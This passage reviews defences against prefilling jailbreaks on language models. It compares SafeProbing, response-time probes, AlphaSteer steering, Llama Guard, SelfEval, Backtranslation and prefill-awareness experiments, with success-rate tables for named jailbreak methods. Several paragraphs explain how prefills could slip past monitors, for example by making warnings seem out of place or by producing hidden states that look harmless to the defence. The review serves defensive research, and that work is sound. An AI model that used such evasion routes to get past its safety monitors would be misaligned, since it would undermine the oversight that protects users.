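| Mistral, AutoDAN-Turbo | 15.2% | 86.9% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Mistral, ReNeLLM | 0.8% | 75.6% | 93.7% | 96.2% |
| Mistral, DRA | 15.6% | 91.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

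On Qwen, a single check at the end achieved almost nothing against AutoDAN-Turbo. Zhao and colleagues found that the signal is strongest right after the model writes something unsafe and weakens as the reply continues. Repeated checks may also do better partly because SafeProbing acts on the lowest score at any checkpoint, so more checks give both harmful and harmless replies more chances to fall below 2.0. A fair comparison would set a separate threshold for the single check so that both versions had the same false positive rate.

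Frequent checks did not cause many false alarms on short prompts. SafeProbing stopped the replies to 18 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts on Qwen and 11 on Mistral, using a fine-tuned copy of the model to compute the score. Without fine-tuning, false alarms rose to 23 on Qwen and 17 on Mistral. The average success rate on the three attacks in the table fell from 93.1% to 90.3% on Qwen and from 97.8% to 87.4% on Mistral.

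None of the seven attacks in SafeProbing's main experiments is a prefilling attack. The method should still work fairly well on them, because a successful prefilling attack produces harmful text, as other successful jailbreaks do. Yang and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal remains detectable while the model continues a prefilled answer, which also supports this. However, SafeProbing's score depends on all the text before the checkpoint, including the prefill, so an attacker might find a prefill that makes the warning seem out of place.

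### The withdrawn results on response-time probes

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, tested this kind of detector on prefills. The detector lets the model generate five tokens after the prefill, averages their hidden states and gives the result to a linear probe. If the probe's output exceeds 0.5, the detector stops the reply and returns a refusal. Mitra reported that the new probe stopped prefill attacks, while several defences that act before generation failed to stop them.

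In November 2026, Mitra added a notice to the paper saying that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported, including the failure of the earlier defences and the success of the probe. Probing the first generated tokens may still work, but the paper is no longer evidence that it does.

According to the notice, a theoretical argument in the paper is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the experiments. It concerns defences that intervene only when a hidden state looks unlike those of harmless inputs. One of them, AlphaSteer, changes a hidden state $h$ to

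$$h' = h + \lambda\, \Delta\, P h,$$

where $P$ is a projection that maps the hidden states of harmless inputs to approximately zero, $\Delta$ is a learned matrix that turns what remains into a push towards refusal, and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

For example, in two dimensions, suppose harmless states lie along the horizontal axis and $P$ keeps only the vertical part. A harmful state at (3, 4) has a vertical part of 4 and receives a strong correction. If an attack moves the state to (5, 0.5), the correction is only an eighth as strong.

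Mitra argues that any such defence, whether it checks once or at every token, must miss an attack whose hidden states look harmless to it. This is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show whether prefills produce such hidden states. Mitra's evidence on that came from the experiments, so the argument doesn't establish that AlphaSteer or similar defences fail on prefills.

### Two positions called the last prompt token

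Mitra's paper describes defences that act on the prompt as unable to detect prefills, while Kwon describes prompt-side monitors as unaffected by them. The two claims are compatible because they concern different positions and tasks.

Both papers refer to the last token of the prompt, but they mean different positions. For Kwon, it is the last token before the reply begins, so the prefill comes after it and can't affect it. Mitra compared the hidden state at the "final-prompt-token" with and without the prefill, which makes sense only if the prompt includes the prefill and ends with the last token the attacker wrote. A defence that reads Mitra's position therefore depends on the attacker's text.

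Steering defences also have a harder task than monitors. A monitor only has to recognise a harmful request so that the software can block it, whereas a steering defence has to make the model refuse while the compliant opening is still in place. Even if it recognises the request correctly, it can fail because the push towards refusal is too weak. The success of Yang and colleagues' J-Anchor suggests that steering can work when it takes its reading from a position the attacker can't reach.

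Before reusing a probe, an operator should therefore check which token it reads when a request contains a prefill. Software that takes the last token of the input will read the attacker's text, even if the developer trained the probe on the end of the user's message.

### Text classifiers on prompts and replies

A text classifier such as Llama Guard is also immune to prefills if it receives only the user's message. Kwon makes this point about Llama Guard but doesn't test it.

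A classifier that reads the reply can also catch attacks in which the user's message looks innocent, but the operator must decide whether to include the prefill in the classifier's input. Leaving it out may give the classifier a fragment that is hard to interpret, while including it may cause the classifier to flag the attacker's words even if the model goes on to refuse. The choice matters most for long prefills, which can contain a large part of a harmful answer.

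Mitra's paper also included a comparison with Llama Guard 3 on prefills, but the notice about the evaluation code applies to that comparison too. Zhao and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether each final output was harmful, so their results can't show how well it works as a filter. An operator who ran the same classifier on every complete reply and blocked whatever it flagged would always score 100% on their benchmark, because the benchmark would count any harmful reply the classifier missed as harmless.

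They did test two other methods that examine a finished reply. SelfEval asks the model whether its own answer is harmful. Backtranslation asks the model to guess what request could have led to the answer, and refuses if the model would refuse the guessed request. These are the average shares of safe outputs over the seven attacks:

| Method | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.0% | 12.3% |
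| SelfEval | 80.1% | 93.6% |
| Backtranslation | 85.5% | 75.1% |
| SafeProbing | 95.1% | 98.2% |

Backtranslation guesses a request that wouldn't contain the attacker's prefilled opening, so the model could respond to it with its normal refusal behaviour. But if the user's message states the harmful request openly, the operator can remove the prefill directly and run the model on that message, without any guessing. Backtranslation would be more useful when the message looks innocent and the prefill contains the harmful part. However, it caused Qwen to refuse 37 safe XSTest prompts and Mistral to refuse 57, far more than SafeProbing did.

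### Asking the model whether it wrote the text

A model might also recognise that someone else wrote the start of its reply. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) call this ability prefill awareness in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They measured it with harmless questions about preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie or blockbuster games. With harmful requests, a model might reject a prefill because of its content, so the rejection would not show whether the model recognised that someone else wrote it.

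They started with 1,527 questions, each in seven wordings, and kept those on which a model always gave the same answer. They then inserted text that argued for one of the two options in one of three places: the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier reply. After the model continued, they asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%, depending on where the text was. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of untouched replies that the model correctly recognises as its own:

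$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{detection rate} + (1 - \text{false positive rate})}{2}.$$

Opus 4.5 never disowned an untouched reply, so its false positive rate was 0%. A balanced accuracy of 68% therefore corresponds to a detection rate of only about 35%, and 55% to a rate of about 9%. Detection also depended heavily on the question asked. With the strongest prompting Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

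Recognising a prefill and resisting it were largely separate, with a correlation of only 0.08 across models and conditions. When the inserted text was the start of the answer, which is closest to a prefilling attack, Opus 4.5 recognised it but still followed it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it resisted the text without recognising that it had been inserted. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected recognition, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected resistance.

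Models also rarely mention a prefill unless someone asks. In another experiment with 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced assistant replies in conversations with text from other sources. Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished the replacements from the originals with an AUROC of 0.80 when asked. When the models only had to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever pointed out a replacement, and almost all replacements went unmentioned.

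Some of the apparent awareness came from accidental clues. In one set of programming transcripts, the evaluation software had inserted hidden formatting tags into GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its answer, and its results changed when the researchers removed them. Some models were also more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. Opus 4.6 disowned almost every programming transcript, including most of its own successful ones.

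Even a perfect detector of this kind would identify only who wrote the text, not its purpose, and the operator's software can already determine who wrote an ordinary prefill. The detector could be more useful when a customer submits a whole conversation containing invented assistant replies. A provider that rejects unfinished assistant messages may still accept such a conversation, and if it doesn't store earlier replies, it can't check who wrote the submitted ones.
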